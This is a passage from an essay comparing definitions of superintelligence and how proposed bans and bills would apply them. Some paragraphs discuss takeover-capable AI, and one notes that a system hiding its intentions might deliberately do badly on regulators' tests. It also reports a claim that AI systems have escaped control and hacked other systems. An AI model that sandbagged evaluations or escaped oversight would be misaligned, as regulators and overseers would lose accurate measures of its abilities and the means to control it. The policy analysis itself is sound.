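The drawback is that the same program can be takeover-capable in one setting and harmless in another. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (March 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith bets that existing AI could defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of everything needed to make more AI. If he is right, building robot factories could make a model takeover-capable without any change to the model.

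A related threshold is whether an AI could get energy, hardware and anything else it needed without further human help. An AI connected to today's internet might do paid work online and order circuit boards. One with only nineteenth-century technology might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer, which would presumably take much more intelligence.

*Transformative AI*, a term that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy popularized, means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It need not be hostile or even very clever, so a merely competent system might qualify if every company used it. A brilliant system would not qualify if its owners kept it locked in a laboratory.

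### Superintelligence in one field, or already here

Companies also use the word for narrower products. In 2025 Microsoft described a system for diagnosing difficult medical cases as a step towards "medical superintelligence". Like Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence", this label names a field, which makes the claim fairly easy to check because researchers can give doctors and the system the same cases.

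Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has promised "personal superintelligence", a term that describes whom the AI would serve more than what it could do. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also predicted AI that beats the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. When a company talks about superintelligence, listeners may not know which of the two it means.

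Smith goes further, saying that AI is already superintelligent. In his essay, which Asia Times republished, he writes that an AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every complex subject at once. Computers had superhuman speed and memory long before chatbots. In his view, they lacked only a roughly human ability to handle language, concepts and patterns, which language models have now supplied. He grants that people are still better at some things, but argues that this doesn't rule out superintelligence, just as his rabbit's better ability to tell sounds apart doesn't mean that humans aren't intelligent.

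Smith defines a superintelligence as a system that can do mental work no human can do and also has broad abilities at about the human level. Without the second requirement, a pocket calculator would qualify. The definition describes something real and important, but it is much weaker than Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, because a system can meet it while being no better than an ordinary adult at much of what people do.

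Smith also suspects that AI may never be much better than people at taste, intuition and judgement, because people may already be close to the theoretical maximum. He says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, but sounds like a fairly smart normal person when talking about where to get lunch. If judgement has such a limit, Yudkowsky's definition allows for a tie, but Bostrom's might be impossible to satisfy, since judgement matters in far more than a few domains.

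People are probably not that close to the best possible performance, though. Employers regularly regret hires, and investors lose money on companies they studied for months. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable with the information available, but probably not all.

### Four systems, seven definitions

| Definition | Stockfish | Public models of late 2026 | Team of 10,000 agents | Superhuman except physically |
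|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's main wording | No | No | No, on present evidence | Yes |
| Superhuman AI | No | Borderline | Borderline | Yes |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | No | No | No | Only if far beyond humanity as a whole |
| Takeover-capable AI | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Depends on its helpers and people's defences |
| Transformative AI | No | Not yet | Not yet | Almost certainly, if people use it widely |
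| Superintelligence in one field | Yes, in chess | Arguably, in some fields | Arguably, in mathematics | Yes, in every cognitive field |
| Smith's usage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on the word "cognitive". Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI because "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. This does make the definition less general, but the omission does little harm in a definition of superintelligence, because a system that could outthink everyone would matter enormously even if it couldn't walk. MIRI's "all capacities" definition might exclude such a system if physical skill counts as a capacity.

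Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish AI that can already do a task from AI that can learn to do it. Bostrom doesn't specify which his definition requires. A system that had never seen a tax return but could master tax law in an hour would fail a surprise test on tax law. Few people would think this made it less of a superintelligence. The definition would be clearer with a stated limit on how long the system may study before each test.

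### One mind or ten thousand

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If all the agents worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent working nonstop.

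If each agent is a separate mind, perhaps none of them is better than a very good mathematician, and the achievement belongs to an organisation. If the team is one mind, it did something that no individual mathematician had managed. It would then be fairer to compare it with a large group of mathematicians, but 10,000 people with 88 hours would probably have spent much of that time dividing up the work.

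Under Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence, the team of agents can count as one system. But one proof shows great ability in only one domain, and the same agents might do badly in another, such as running a hospital.

How well AI agents coordinate probably matters more than how many there are. Ten thousand copies can act almost like a single agent if they share their results and pursue one goal, but not if they work for different customers and never communicate. The most cautious approach is to compare all AI systems, taken together, with as much of humanity's intelligence as people can coordinate. This guards against the mistake of testing one copy at a time, finding each harmless, and then running a million of them.

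### What the statements and bills say

Several recent proposals would ban superintelligence, and each needs a definition of it. It may soon matter in court whether a team counts as one system, or a chatbot as a superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The definition appears above the statement itself, in a paragraph of context describing what leading AI companies say they want to build.

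A month later MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In summarising Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence there as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the book says "almost every mental task".

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. It defines superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The conditions are that it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, that it matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and that it can potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

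Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill in September 2026. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would count as superintelligence if it either matched or exceeded human abilities across a "broad range" of domains or could disempower humanity. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentions systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

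Sanders and Casar introduced the bill itself 20 days later. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the first alternative now covers systems that beat humans in "most" domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), shortens this to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which leaves out the number of domains.

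In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it but may consider narrower measures on national security. Sobel has also argued for the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which defines superintelligence entirely by its effects.

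| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Would it cover the public models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI that matches humans in most domains, works autonomously and could change itself | Arguable |
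| Sanders and Casar's summary | AI that matches humans in a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | Probably |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan describes it | AI that beats humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends which humans |
| Kill switch amendment | AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | Depends how one reads the three effects |

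"Match or exceed" is much easier to satisfy than "significantly outperform", and "most domains" is much easier than "all". None of the American wordings specifies whether the humans are typical adults or the best experts. If they are typical adults, the strongest public models probably already match them across a broad range of tasks, and a permanent ban on superintelligence could cover products people use every day. Casar seems to intend something narrower, since Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

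The kill switch amendment has the opposite difficulty. It requires all three of its listed effects, so a system that could escape oversight and cripple the electricity grid might not count if international stability survived. Yet a narrow hacking program might meet all three conditions while being useless at everything else. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI has already escaped control and hacked other companies' systems.

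### What a regulator could test

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful definition of an AI goal: it should be achievable in theory, be consistent, and let people assess progress towards it. They fault OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", on the last requirement because the list of tasks would keep growing. "All cognitive tasks" is worse in this respect because it also includes unpaid tasks.

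A regulator could fix a list of 1,000 tasks, but requiring a win on all of them would make the result very sensitive to testing errors. If a machine really is better than people at every task on the list, and each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding otherwise, the probability that it passes every test is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The regulator would almost certainly conclude that it was not a superintelligence. If the law required a win on only 95% of the tasks, the same machine would almost certainly pass.

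A developer could also avoid a ban on machines better than people at "all" tasks by making its model bad at one, such as writing limericks. The American bills partly close this loophole by covering systems that someone could "easily" modify to have the missing abilities, but they leave open whether connecting 10,000 copies of a permitted model counts as an easy modification.

A ban on developing superintelligence needs signs that appear before the machine is built, because even a perfect test can only be run on a system that already exists. If the ban covered only machines that are better than humans in every respect, a permanent weakness in some minor skill could keep it from ever applying, however dangerous the machine was.

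According to Roll Call, the Sanders–Casar bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. A regulator can test for each of these separately, but some are common. Many language models can deceive people when asked to play a bluffing game, so the rule would need a threshold for deception.

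Another approach is to limit the amount of calculation used in training, which developers can estimate before they start. This is fairer to someone who faces up to 20 years in prison, the maximum penalty in the Sanders–Casar bill, than a rule about abilities that nobody can predict. The three proposals that do this set very different limits:

| Proposal | Number of operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
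| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 to 10^24 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 | Training is forbidden |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Work stops until a new department sets rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | above 10^26 | Developer must take part in government tests |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would ban a repeat of that training run, but the run is below the thresholds in both American bills.

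Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training because, they admit, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, then within seven years a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^24. To slow this down, their treaty also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, but someone then has to judge which research does.

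Regulators can't safely test for takeover capability by letting a system try. They can test some of the skills it would need, such as hacking, planning and hiding its intentions, but a system good at hiding its intentions might deliberately do badly on the other tests. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the world changed, for example after a country connected its power stations to the internet.

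### Reasons to keep the old meaning

Bostrom's definition classifies the four systems in the table more clearly than most rival definitions. It excludes the chess engine and today's models, includes the imaginary system, and doesn't depend on how well people have defended their power stations. It is vague about borderline cases, but no existing system is close to borderline. That may change within a few years if models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026.

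The definition also makes the word harder to use in advertising. "Superintelligence" used to suggest a difference in kind, like that between Superman and the strongest weightlifter. Politicians as well as companies are now weakening that meaning. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". That usage would count every AI system as superintelligence, including spam filters.

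Calling chatbots superintelligent could make warnings about superintelligence sound absurd. Someone who uses the word that way might suppose that the Future of Life Institute's signatories want to ban chatbots, or conclude that superintelligence arrived some time ago and turned out to be fairly harmless. But experience with chatbots isn't evidence about the machines Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

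Nobody can make the public keep to a definition. Researchers also need a word for systems that are better than people in many ways but far from unbeatable, and many will call them superintelligent. Those who insist on the old meaning may spend a lot of time arguing about words. An ugly phrase such as "overwhelming superintelligence" is easier to keep to one meaning, but few people outside the field will know what it means. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the British House of Lords was still hearing in January 2026 that the definition was debated.

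A law to prevent superintelligence doesn't have to settle this debate, because it can use a different test for violations. Scher and colleagues keep a very demanding definition of superintelligence, but inspectors under their treaty would mostly count chips and check what people were using them for.
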